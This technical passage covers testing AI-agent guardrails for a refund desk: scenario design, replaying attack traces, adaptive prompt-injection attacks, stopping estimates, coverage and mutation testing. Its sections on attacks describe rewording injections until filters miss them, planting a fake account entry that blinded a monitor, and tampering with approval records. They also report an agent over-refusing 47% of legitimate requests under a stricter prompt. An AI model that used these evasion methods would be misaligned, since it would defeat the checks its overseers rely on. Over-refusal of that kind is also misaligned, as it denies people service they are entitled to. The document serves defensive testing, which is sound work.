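A live agent also has to carry on after a refusal, while a scripted test can end there. *Reason Less, Verify More* added four checks to an airline agent running GPT-4o-mini. On the 26 tasks where a check refused an action, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A refusal can prevent a wrong cancellation, but the agent then has to find the right thing to do, and about two in three runs on these tasks still failed.

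Live conversations are also the natural way to test rules that need judgement. R1, R2 and R3 depend on facts the layer can look up, but for other rules no field separates a forbidden request from a permitted one. Suppose the shop forbids the support agent from discussing an order with anyone who falsely claims to act for the customer. The call to read_customer looks the same whether "I'm her son and she's in hospital" is true or false. To enforce this rule, the layer needs a model that classifies the conversation, and testing that model takes realistic conversations.

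### Noise, expense and unattempted violations

An agent can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Without the checks, the airline agent succeeded in 29.6% of single runs, but it succeeded in all five runs on only 8.0% of tasks. A tester should therefore run each scenario several times and report how many runs broke the rule.

Another problem is that stronger models attempt fewer forbidden actions, so fewer runs test the rule. The checks refused at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini, but in only 43 of 250 with GPT-5.2. If the payments agent attempted a forbidden refund at the lower rate, a result of "no violations in 250 runs" would be based on only 43 runs that tested the rule. A tester would need about 580 runs to see 100 attempts.

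Every run also costs money, since it uses the agent, usually a second model to play the customer, and possibly a third to judge the outcome. When a live run turns up a new forbidden call, the tester should copy it into a script, which can repeat it at almost no cost.

### From a prohibition to a set of scenarios

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* (June 2026) introduces an open-source tool that turns a written rule into live tests. A model first expands the rule into a list of forbidden and permitted behaviours, which people can edit. The developer then chooses what should vary between cases. Based on those choices, the tool generates conversations, runs the agent through them and records its tool calls. A model then judges each record and cites the listed behaviour and the agent's action that led to its verdict.

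A tester can follow much the same procedure without the tool:

1. List what the prohibition forbids, and the similar behaviour it permits.
2. Write scenarios that vary the subject of the request, the tools involved, the number of turns and the pressure on the agent.
3. Run the real agent and record the full trace, meaning every message, tool call, result and decision in order.
4. Freeze the cases before trying any fix, and run every fix on the same cases.
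5. Test the chosen fix on a held-out set, which nobody used while designing it.

For R2, the second step might look like this:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Reason for the refund | Returned goods; a duplicate charge; a parcel that never arrived |
| Tools | The agent has the order details already; it must call lookup_order first |
| Customer messages | One; ten |
| Pressure | None; an urgent deadline; a claim that a manager has agreed; an instruction hidden in the order notes |

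That makes 48 combinations. None of the variations changes the right answer, because R2 forbids a $900 refund without a recorded approval, however urgent the request is. Adding a permitted twin for each case brings the total to 96 cases, and running each five times makes 480 runs.

Freezing the cases matters because a new batch may be easier, which would look like an improvement. The held-out set guards against a fix that works only on the cases its designer saw. For example, a filter for "my manager has agreed" could do well on the frozen cases but fail when a customer mentioned a supervisor.

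Pressure can also come from the agent's surroundings. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) kept the wording of ordinary computer tasks but changed the files and settings around them so that a tempting shortcut would do damage. They always left a safe way to finish, and used only tasks that the agent could complete in their original form. The agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, a model that judged each action before it ran, unsafe completions fell only to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28.

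R3 suits this design well. The tester asks the support agent to tell the courier that a parcel arrived damaged and to apologise to the customer. The agent can do this safely by emailing the courier before opening the customer's record. If it opens the record first, it can't finish the task without breaking R3.

Microsoft reports that its judging models' verdicts typically matched people's in 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with each other in about 90%. That may be good enough for deciding whether a customer was being coercive, but checking the payment ledger is a better way to judge R2.

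### Microsoft's bank agent

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) applies ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank support. The bank's rule required verified authorization before the agent read or changed the data of any sensitive client, such as a VIP. A gate in the deposit service enforced this correctly, but developers later added services for loans, brokerage and client records that never called the gate.

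ASSERT generated conversations about all four kinds of record, and the traces showed tool calls reaching sensitive data with no check. Testing the gate alone could not have revealed this, because the gate worked whenever a service called it.

The team fixed the problem with a rule in the Agent Control Specification (ACS), Microsoft's open format for governance layers. ACS defines eight interception points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, where a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The new rule disregards which service a record came from and checks only its risk tier, a field that all four services supply. For comparison, the team also tried a stronger prompt. These are the results on the same 72 frozen cases:

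| Version | Forbidden behaviour | Permitted behaviour mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Stronger prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Fixed ACS rule | 0% | 0% |

Of the 72 cases, 8% is about six and 6% is about four, so the prompt reduced the count by two at most. A judge that disagrees with people on one case in ten could produce that difference by mistake. The result for the fixed rule is more convincing, because anyone can read the rule and see why it covers all four services.

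The published code still treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so a fifth service that omitted the field would escape the rule, as loans did. The rule for reading data also acts after the tool has run, by withholding the result from the agent. A check at that point couldn't stop a payment at the refund desk, because the money would already have been sent.

The second fault involved people who pressed the agent to act on unverified authority. Their requests were otherwise well formed, so no fixed rule could identify them. The agent's prompt already stated that confirming a person's identity doesn't establish what they are authorized to do, and a keyword filter provided a further check. Microsoft froze a set of 120 new cases and used it to compare the original agent with two fixes, a stronger prompt and a classifier invoked through ACS.

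Both fixes reduced the forbidden behaviour to 0%, so measuring only violations would not have distinguished them. But with the stronger prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the permitted behaviour, for example by refusing people who were entitled to the service. With the classifier, it mishandled 27%, the same as the original agent.

Microsoft built the agent, the test generator and the fixes, and presents these synthetic cases as an illustration of the method. The cases are good evidence that such a gap can arise and that live tests can find it, but weak evidence of how well either fix would work elsewhere. Few banks would accept an agent that fails more than a quarter of legitimate requests.

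### Wrongful refusals

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that evaluations consistently report how many attacks a defence stops, but mostly leave out how often it stops legitimate work. A defence that blocked 40% of ordinary requests would be useless in practice, but it would look excellent in such an evaluation if it also blocked 95% of attacks.

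The two rates need separate columns. In an example from ASSERT's launch, a travel agent broke its policy in three of five scenarios and refused too much in two. Averaging the rates would hide that the agent was both too permissive and too strict.

It also helps to count wrongful refusals for each rule, because an overall improvement can hide a rule that is usually wrong. The four airline checks together raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, even though one of them was right in only 5% of its refusals. Another was right in all 161 of its refusals.

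### Replaying recorded attacks

With full traces, a tester can try a new rule on old runs without running the agent again. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using two public collections. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in data can divert an agent from its task. STAC consists of chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but do damage together.

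The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or sending money. They then ran MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against a logical formula, over the recorded runs:

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
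| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. It flagged harmless runs mostly because the records lacked approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained one, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. R2 would likewise flag every refund above $500 if the records contained no approvals.

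Better logging alone would not fix this. In AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and never speaks again, so no one has a chance to approve anything. Only six of the 483 STAC chains include a recorded approval. By contrast, in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark where users take part throughout, customers gave permission before a change in 52.5% of recorded runs. Neither attack collection includes event times, so neither can be used to test approvals that expire.

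The researchers propose that every event record twelve fields: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, state before, state after, and trust domain (whether the information came from somewhere trustworthy). R2 depends on the approval ID and the time, and R3 depends on the session ID and the recipient.

A more specific rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

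But an attacker can write into some of the text the monitor reads. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account entry, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, and the same attack never worked. The weak and repaired rules had identical detection and false-alarm rates on the original traces, so only an attack aimed at the rule could reveal the difference.

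A replay can show that a monitor would have objected to a call, but it can't show how the agent would have reacted to being stopped.

### Fixed suites and adapting attackers

A fixed suite sends the same attacks every time, but an adapting attacker learns which attempts succeed and changes the next one accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adapting attacks on 12 defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. The adapting attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

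Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with a much cheaper attacker. A language model rewrote the planted text for six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. These are some of the success rates against an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adapting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
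| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, partly by a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% |

An attacker can get past a filter by rewording an instruction until it reads like ordinary data. Rewording worked best when the user let the data determine what the agent should do, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On these tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

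Rewording an attack is less useful against a layer that restricts actions, because no wording adds issue_refund to the triage agent's list of allowed actions. Three of the four defences of this kind kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task on the models in the main comparison. Defences in both groups also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut it by a quarter to a half, and DRIFT lowered it by 18 to 25 percentage points on two of the models. Progent, which checks each tool call against explicit rules, lowered it by at most 7 points.

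*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also found that Progent remained effective. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack took Progent into account. The study used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a more capable attacker might succeed more often.

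Other results vary with the model and the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and the gap was about half as large on another model. *MetaPI* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with adaptive attacks and found no defence that did well on both security and ordinary work. But *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo on the same model and found that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks.

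A small gap may therefore mean that the defence is strong, that the attacker is weak, or that the model ignores the attacks even without the defence. Running the same attacks with the defence switched off helps to distinguish these explanations. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence added to that agent would have scored close to perfect.

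A fixed suite's score also becomes less informative with age. Developers repair the failures it reveals, and each repair raises the score whether or not it stops similar attacks. Filters can overfit to the wording of published attacks. The shop adds tools and changes its policy, and the old attacks may no longer work on a newer model. The suite is still worth running after every change because it shows whether an old fault has come back, but estimating what a determined attacker could do requires new attacks.

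In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a finite set of axioms can't settle every mathematical question. Adding a guardrail for each newly discovered prompt doesn't solve the problem, because another prompt will always get through.

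The result applies most directly to guardrails that have to recognise harmful intent in language, such as the classifier for false claims of authority. R2 compares a number with 500 and looks up an approval, so a clever prompt can persuade the agent to request the refund but can't change the comparison. An attacker would do better to tamper with the data R2 checks, perhaps by adding a false entry to the approval record. The adversarial suite for R2 should concentrate on such attempts.

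### When to stop

Live testing has no natural end, since another run might always reveal something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that it will. The tester counts the types of violation seen exactly once and divides by the number of attempts. With 400 attempts and six such types,

chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ 6/400 = 1.5%.

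To see why, imagine that any one of the 400 attempts came last. It would have shown a new type only if none of the other 399 had shown the same one. That is true of six attempts, so six in 400 would have shown a new type.

At a 1.5% chance per attempt, the tester can expect to need about 67 attempts to find the next new type of violation. If an attempt costs $2, that is about $130, which the shop can weigh against the harm an undiscovered violation might do. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six events, and the true chance could easily be 3%. It also doesn't measure how serious the next violation would be.

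The calculation assumes that attempts are independent draws from the same mix of scenarios, against the same version of the layer. Five runs of one scenario will tend to show the same violation five times, which makes single sightings rarer and the estimate too low, so using 400 different scenarios is safer. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a type of violation, and restart the count after any repair to the layer. If no violation has appeared, the formula gives 0%, but this does not mean the risk is zero (a later section covers what such a result can show).

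An adapting attacker breaks the assumption because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. An attacker who finds one weakness may exploit it for the next hundred attempts, and the estimate then falls because no new types appear, even though nobody is looking for other weaknesses. An attacker who meets only refusals may switch to a method unlike any in the first 400 attempts, and the 1.5% does not account for that method. PIGuard let none of the fixed attacks through, so the formula would have given 0% just before the adapting attacker reached 28%.

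A tester can limit how many attempts such an attacker gets and report how the success rate rises with that limit. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under adaptive attacks on coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A test that allowed only one attempt would have greatly understated the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

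NIST recommends continuing to test until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. At the refund desk, that threshold should reflect the total an attacker could take before somebody noticed, because a method that works once for $900 will probably work again.

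## Measuring how many prohibitions the tests cover

Coverage is the share of the listed violations that the tests attempt, whereas the Good-Turing estimate concerns violations that nobody has seen yet. The choice of denominator can change the coverage figure more than the tests do. For example, one small suite for the refund desk covers 100% of the rules but only 35% of the forbidden cases.

### One suite, several percentages

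The refund desk's three rules forbid ten cases:

- R1 forbids six pairs of agent and tool.
- R2 forbids a refund above $500 in three cases: there is no approval, the approval is for another refund, or an agent recorded the approval.
- R3 forbids one case, an email to somebody else after the agent has read a customer's record.

An approval that arrives after the payment isn't a fourth case for R2, because no approval is on record when the layer decides.

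Suppose calls can reach the tools through two interception points, a tool wrapper and a gateway. The layer could stop a forbidden call at one and miss it at the other, so there are twenty cases to test.

The suite has seven negative tests, all at the wrapper. Four test R1. In three of these, triage calls a different one of its three forbidden tools, and in the fourth, support calls issue_refund. Two test R2 with a $900 refund request, one with no approval and one with an approval for another refund. The last tests R3 by having support read a customer's record and then email a courier. Each test also has permitted twins and a positive control, which don't count towards the seven.

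| What the tester counts | Total | Covered by the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Conditions that the tests show can change a decision | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Forbidden cases at the wrapper | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Forbidden pairs of agent and tool | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Interception points | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Forbidden cases at both points | 20 | 7 (35%) |

All six figures are correct, but the last is the most useful for deciding whether to rely on the layer, because only it reflects every gap: the two untested pairs, the untested kind of approval, and the untested gateway.

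Coverage also falls when someone changes the desk without updating the tests. If the shop adds a store-credit tool that only payments may use, R1 gains two forbidden pairs and R2 gains three cases. The total rises from 20 to 30, and coverage drops to 23%.

### Rule coverage

*Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Yu, 2006) proposed the first coverage measures for access control policies. It uses XACML, a standard language for such policies. In its model, each rule has a target (who is acting, on what, and how) and may also have a condition. A request covers a rule if it matches the rule's target. Condition coverage records whether the tests have made each condition both true and false, so there are twice as many outcomes to cover as conditions.

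By this definition, a test can cover a prohibition without attempting anything forbidden. R2's target is any refund, while the amount and the approval belong to its condition, so a $40 refund by payments covers R2. It also covers R1, which applies to every call. An email that support sends before opening any record covers R3. Those two legitimate calls would give 100% rule coverage.

Martin and colleagues generated 50 random requests for each of ten policies. The requests covered every rule in eight of the policies, and 92% and 85% of the rules in the other two. When the researchers made faulty copies of the policies, the same requests exposed only 51.8% of the faults on average.

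They also measured the coverage of tests that people had written. XACML's conformance suite, which was not designed for high policy coverage, covered every rule but only half of the condition outcomes for 172 of 234 policies. Many of these policies had one rule and one request, which made the condition true but never false. In two other policies, a request covered the rule but gave a person's age twice, so evaluating the condition produced an error instead of true or false.

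The tests for a conference reviewing system missed 4 of its 15 rules. One was the last rule, a "Deny" that could match any request. R1's default denial serves the same purpose at the refund desk, and a suite that includes no unlisted pair would leave it untested too.

### Condition coverage

Avionics engineers use a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) gives the example of the decision "X and Y". Three of the four combinations are enough: both true, only X true, and only Y true.

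R3 has this form because it denies an email if the agent has read a customer's record and the recipient is not that customer. The three tests are the forbidden email, an email to the customer whose record the agent read, and an email to the courier before the agent has opened any record. The last two are permitted twins of the first, so a negative test with one twin for each condition already meets the standard.

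R2 has three conditions, which make eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Amount | The approval names this refund | A human recorded it | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| $900 | No | Yes | Deny |
| $900 | Yes | No | Deny |
| $400 | No | Yes | Allow |

The second and third tests each differ from the first in one condition, and the fourth differs from the second only in the amount. The seven-test suite lacks the third test, so it covers five of the six conditions but doesn't show whether the layer checks who recorded the approval.

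None of these four tests includes a refund request with no approval at all, because an approval for another order is enough to make the second condition false. If the layer crashed on an empty approval record and then allowed the request, it would pass all four tests and still pay $900 to anyone who asked. The list of forbidden cases includes a refund with no approval, so a tester needs both the list and the conditions.

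*Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) found that rule coverage was "far from adequate" for revealing most defects, while MC/DC tests did very well. But in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies* (2020), the same researchers reported that MC/DC tests caught few of the planted faults in several policies. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) examined five testing methods and found that each has types of fault it can never reveal. Full condition coverage is therefore much better evidence than full rule coverage, but it will still miss some faults.

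### Coverage of forbidden pairs

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) uses the structure of a multi-agent system to count the items that tests should exercise. These items are each agent, each allowed pair of agent and tool, each forbidden pair, and each route by which one agent hands work to another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted these lists from ten systems written with OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK.

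Of the 403 items across the ten systems, 248 were forbidden pairs of an agent and a tool, so a suite that exercised every agent, allowed tool and handoff would still leave 62% of the items untested. The largest system has 12 agents and 12 tools, and allows 12 of the 144 pairs.

If a test of a forbidden pair ends without a call, the framework counts the pair as covered only if there is explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a recorded refusal. A tester of a governance layer should accept only a blocked call as evidence, because a request that the model refuses in text never reaches the layer.

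In the experiment, a language model wrote messages to tempt each agent into using each forbidden tool, with up to five attempts per pair of agent and tool. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, and made the intended forbidden call for 23 of the 248 pairs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count these as 23 violations, so a low number reflects well on the agents. But the other 225 tests never exercised the enforcement for their intended pair, whereas a script could have attempted all 248 forbidden calls.

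The framework's total leaves out any pair that the specification lists as neither allowed nor forbidden. This made no difference in the ten systems, where every pair was one or the other, but it would miss prohibitions at the refund desk, where default denial forbids such pairs too. The tester should therefore count every pair that isn't on the allowed list.

The framework also gives a score of 100% when there are no prohibitions to cover, so a policy file that failed to load would get a perfect score. Printing "0 of 0" would make the problem obvious.

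### Coverage of histories

R3 is harder to count because it depends on the order of calls. With three tools, the support agent can make 59,049 different sequences of ten calls, not counting differences in the calls' arguments.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, estimates the total from the runs themselves. It treats the sequence of actions and tools in a run as a path, and applies a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

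estimated total ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂),

where d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Many paths seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen.

Suppose the runs show 20 distinct paths, of which eight appeared once and four twice. The estimated total is 28, so coverage is 71%. If the next run shows a new path, the count rises to 21, with nine seen once. The estimate then rises to about 31, and coverage falls to 67% even though the tests have improved. *AgentAssay* acknowledges this effect and shows that it fades as paths accumulate, but it makes the score a poor target, since a team could raise it by deleting the latest run.

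Most of those paths also have nothing to do with R3. It is more useful to group histories by the facts that R3 depends on, namely whose records the agent has opened and who will receive the email:

| Records opened | Recipient | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Allows |
| One | That customer | Allows |
| One | Anyone else | Forbids |
| Two or more | One of those customers | Forbids |
| Two or more | Anyone else | Forbids |

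The seven-test suite covers one of the three forbidden situations. Counting them separately would raise the total from 20 to 24 and lower the suite's coverage from 35% to 29%.

However, grouping ignores the length of the history, so five short tests could cover every row and still miss a layer that, after ten calls, no longer accounts for an earlier record read. The tester should also report the largest number of calls tried between the read and the email.

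### Coverage of interception points

A tester who counts only interception points reaches 100% coverage with one test at each. The tester learns little from that figure, because the gateway might enforce R1 correctly but lose the argument that R2 needs. It is better to count each combination of forbidden case and interception point.

If all seven tests can run on the gateway, adding them there would raise coverage from 7 to 14 of 20 with hardly any new code. Writing the three missing tests for the wrapper would raise it only to 10.

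But the percentage gives every case equal weight. One of the missing tests has the payments agent record its own approval. If the layer accepts that approval, the agent can pay out any amount. Another missing test has the payments agent open a customer's record, which is bad but would probably cost the shop less. It makes sense to write the approval test first, although it covers only one of the twenty cases.

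### Coverage of written instructions

Some prohibitions exist only as sentences in an agent's instructions. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measure how much of such text gets tested in an agent's runs. They study skills, which are files of instructions an agent loads for a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets.

A language model first rewrites each instruction in the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". People then correct the list, removing background text and splitting compound instructions. The list still includes prohibitions, such as the rule that an agent modifying a spreadsheet with established formatting shall not impose a conflicting standard format.

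This produced 4,283 constraints from 202 skills. A second model read the record of each run and labelled each relevant constraint as not covered, pass or fail. A failure counts as covered because the run tested the constraint. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51% across five combinations of agent software and model. Even runs that completed their task covered only 50% to 61% of the constraints.

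The labelling model agreed with people on whether a constraint was covered in 88.58% of sampled cases, compared with 98.05% agreement between two people. If all its errors went in one direction, measured coverage would be off by about 11 percentage points. Correcting an error of that size would probably still leave coverage low, but it might change the ranking of the five combinations.

Skill Coverage measures the agent, so it can't be used to measure coverage of the layer. Suppose a customer asks for $900 without approval and the payments agent declines. Tan and colleagues' method would label R2 as covered and passed, but a tester of the layer should record the case as untested.

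### What coverage cannot see

The coverage percentage counts only the forbidden cases on the list. For example, two refunds of $450 get around R2, but no forbidden case describes them, so a suite that covered all twenty cases would still leave this workaround untested. Deleting a difficult case that the tests don't cover even raises the percentage. The tester should state the version of the list alongside every published coverage figure, and ask for a reason whenever somebody removes a case.

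Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks the result of a request or only makes the request. A test could request the $900 refund and pass even though the money went out, because it never checks the ledger. Kahani and Bagherzadeh make this point about their own framework in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), warning that full structural coverage can leave realistic faults undetected.

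In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) show how common both problems are. They examined the tests of ten widely used open-source agent systems, concentrating on the code that handles a model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines of that code. They then planted small faults in it. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that was run by tests that still passed. A coverage report would reveal only the first group, because it would count the code in the second as covered.

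Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 points where this code chooses between actions. Tests had exercised every outcome at 26% of the points and no outcome at 50%. Coverage was highest at points that enforce a policy, where tests had exercised every outcome at 15 of 30. They suggest that these points are easy to test because a tester can substitute a fake policy check that returns whatever answer the test needs. Such a test shows that the agent's code obeys a denial, but it would still pass if the real policy allowed the call.

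To exclude such tests, the tester can count a forbidden case as covered only if its test's positive control succeeds and the test checks the attempt, the decision and its reason, the effect, and the record. The tester can then find out whether those checks work by weakening the rules on purpose, as the next section describes.

### Reporting untested and untestable cases

Banks need to explain such gaps to people who didn't run the tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each deployed agent. The testing behind the document includes a record of which operating conditions, actions, possible consequences, evaluation methods and safeguards the tests covered, with the gaps flagged. The document lists permitted and prohibited actions separately. It also labels the source of each important entry as measured, taken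 from the configuration, taken from a document, attested by a named owner, or absent.

Hsu and colleagues don't combine the measures into one score. An agent that fails a required minimum can't receive the document, however good its averages are. The proposal is a working draft and gives no formula for the coverage record, so two banks could still choose different totals. Its most useful idea for a test suite is the label "absent", which records a gap where readers can see it.

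At the refund desk, the measuring program can create all twenty entries from the policy before any test runs, and mark each one "untested" until a result replaces that label. Suppose one of the seven tests crashes and the other six pass. Suppose also that the gateway cannot detect which records an agent has read, so nobody can test R3 there.

| Status | Wrapper | Gateway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
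| Passed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No result (the test crashed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Untested | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Untestable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The result is "6 of 20 passed, none failed, 14 unknown", not "6 of 6".

Tests with a live agent may need one more status, because an agent can pass some runs and fail others. *AgentAssay* returns "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell whether the agent meets a required pass rate. For a required rate of 85%, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive, while 180 in 200 are enough to show that the agent meets it.

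The untestable case should stay in the total because the support agent can still send the forbidden email through the gateway, where the layer can't stop it. Some testers would remove the case, since no amount of work can cover it. Martin and colleagues expected testers to be able to reach 100%, and suggested that people could delete any part of a policy that no request can reach, like dead code in a program. That works for a rule that can never apply, but this prohibition still applies.

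The case should therefore stay in the total, with a note of what else prevents the email, such as a network rule that forces all mail through the wrapper. If the testers need a reachable target, the shop can set it at 19 cases and list the twentieth beside it.

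## Checking the tests by weakening the rules on purpose

A tester can weaken a rule and rerun the tests to find out whether the suite would detect a forbidden action getting through. If the tester raises R2's limit from $500 to $5,000 and every test still passes, the suite has a gap. Programmers call this method mutation testing.

### The procedure

A mutation operator is a recipe for one small change, such as "delete a rule" or "raise a limit". Applying it at one place in the policy gives a mutant. A tester at the refund desk would work like this:

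1. Run the suite on the real policy. Every test has to pass, or a later failure means nothing.
2. Choose the operators and apply each one wherever it fits, with one change per mutant.
3. Load a mutant into the test copy of the layer, and check in the log that this version of the policy is the one running.
4. Run the suite. If at least one test now fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived.
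5. Restore the real policy and repeat with the next mutant.
6. Examine each survivor. Either a test is missing, or the change makes no difference to any decision and the mutant is equivalent.

The mutation score is then

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Step 3 matters because a mutant can fail to load. If the layer fails closed, it then refuses everything, so the permitted twins fail and the tester wrongly counts the mutant as killed. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes seven occasions on which the measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing, including one with a perfect score. A mutant on which the tests reach no verdict must also stay in the total, because leaving out such cases made the gates in *Bounded Loops* look perfect.

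Xu and colleagues set out three things a test must do to kill a mutated policy. The call has to reach the changed part, the changed part has to give a different result from the original, and that difference has to change the final decision. A $10,000 refund without approval reaches R2's limit, but it can't kill the mutant that raises the limit from $500 to $5,000, because it is above both. If a mutant lets triage call issue_refund and the test has triage request $900, R1 no longer denies the call, but R2 still does, so the final decision stays the same.

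That last test can detect the weakened rule if it also checks the reason for the denial, because the denial now cites R2 instead of R1. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) studied a gate that checks agents' commands before they run. Comparing only the verdicts missed six changes that altered the stated reason, and checking the reason caught five of them.

Jing's tests eventually killed 46 of 50 mutants. Three of the four survivors pointed to missing test cases. Whether the fourth survived depended on which files were on the test machine, and deleting one decoy file raised the score from 92% to 94%. Leftover orders and approvals could have the same effect at the refund desk, which is another reason to start every run from a fresh copy of the data.

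### Loosened and tightened rules

A mutant can loosen a rule, so that the layer allows something it should refuse, or tighten it, so that the layer refuses something it should allow. Negative tests rarely catch a tightened rule, because the layer still refuses everything it refused before. A negative test that requires exactly one reason for the refusal may fail if the tightened rule adds a second. Catching the change reliably requires a permitted twin, which attempts a legitimate action and fails if the layer blocks it.

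The same operator can loosen one rule and tighten another. For example, an operator that makes a rule's condition always true would turn "payments may issue a refund if it is $500 or less" into a rule that allows every refund, and "deny a refund if it is above $500 and has no approval" into one that blocks every refund. It is therefore better to sort the results by their effect on decisions than by operator, and to score loosened and tightened rules separately.

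### Twelve mutants of the refund desk's policy

The suite from the coverage section has seven negative tests: four for R1, two for R2 and one for R3. Suppose its author had used $10,000 for both R2 tests instead of $900, on the theory that a bigger violation makes a stronger test. These are the results for the seven tests alone, without their twins:

| | Change to the policy | Effect | Test that kills it |
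|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage may call read_customer. | Loosens R1 | Triage calls read_customer. |
| 2 | Triage may call send_email. | Loosens R1 | Triage calls send_email. |
| 3 | Triage may call issue_refund. | Loosens R1 | Triage calls issue_refund. |
| 4 | Support may call issue_refund. | Loosens R1 | Support calls issue_refund. |
| 5 | Payments may call read_customer. | Loosens R1 | None |
| 6 | Payments may call send_email. | Loosens R1 | None |
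| 7 | R2's limit is $5,000. | Loosens R2 | None |
| 8 | R2 accepts an approval for any refund. | Loosens R2 | Payments requests $10,000 with an approval for another refund. |
| 9 | R2 is deleted. | Loosens R2 | Either R2 test |
| 10 | R3 is deleted. | Loosens R3 | Support reads a record, then emails a courier. |
| 11 | R2 also applies at exactly $500. | Tightens R2 | None |
| 12 | R3 bars all email after a read. | Tightens R3 | None |

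The suite kills seven of the twelve, or 58%. That is seven of the ten loosened rules and neither of the tightened ones. (Mutant 9 is the positive control for R2 under another name, since both switch the rule off and expect the test to notice.)

Mutants 5 and 6 survive because no test has the payments agent call either tool. The count of forbidden pairs had already shown this gap, and two more scripts will close it.

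No coverage figure would have exposed mutant 7, because the suite does attempt a refund above $500 with no approval, so that case counts as covered. But the test can distinguish the two limits only if the amount falls between them. A $900 refund would work, but $500.01 is better because it would also catch a limit of $501.

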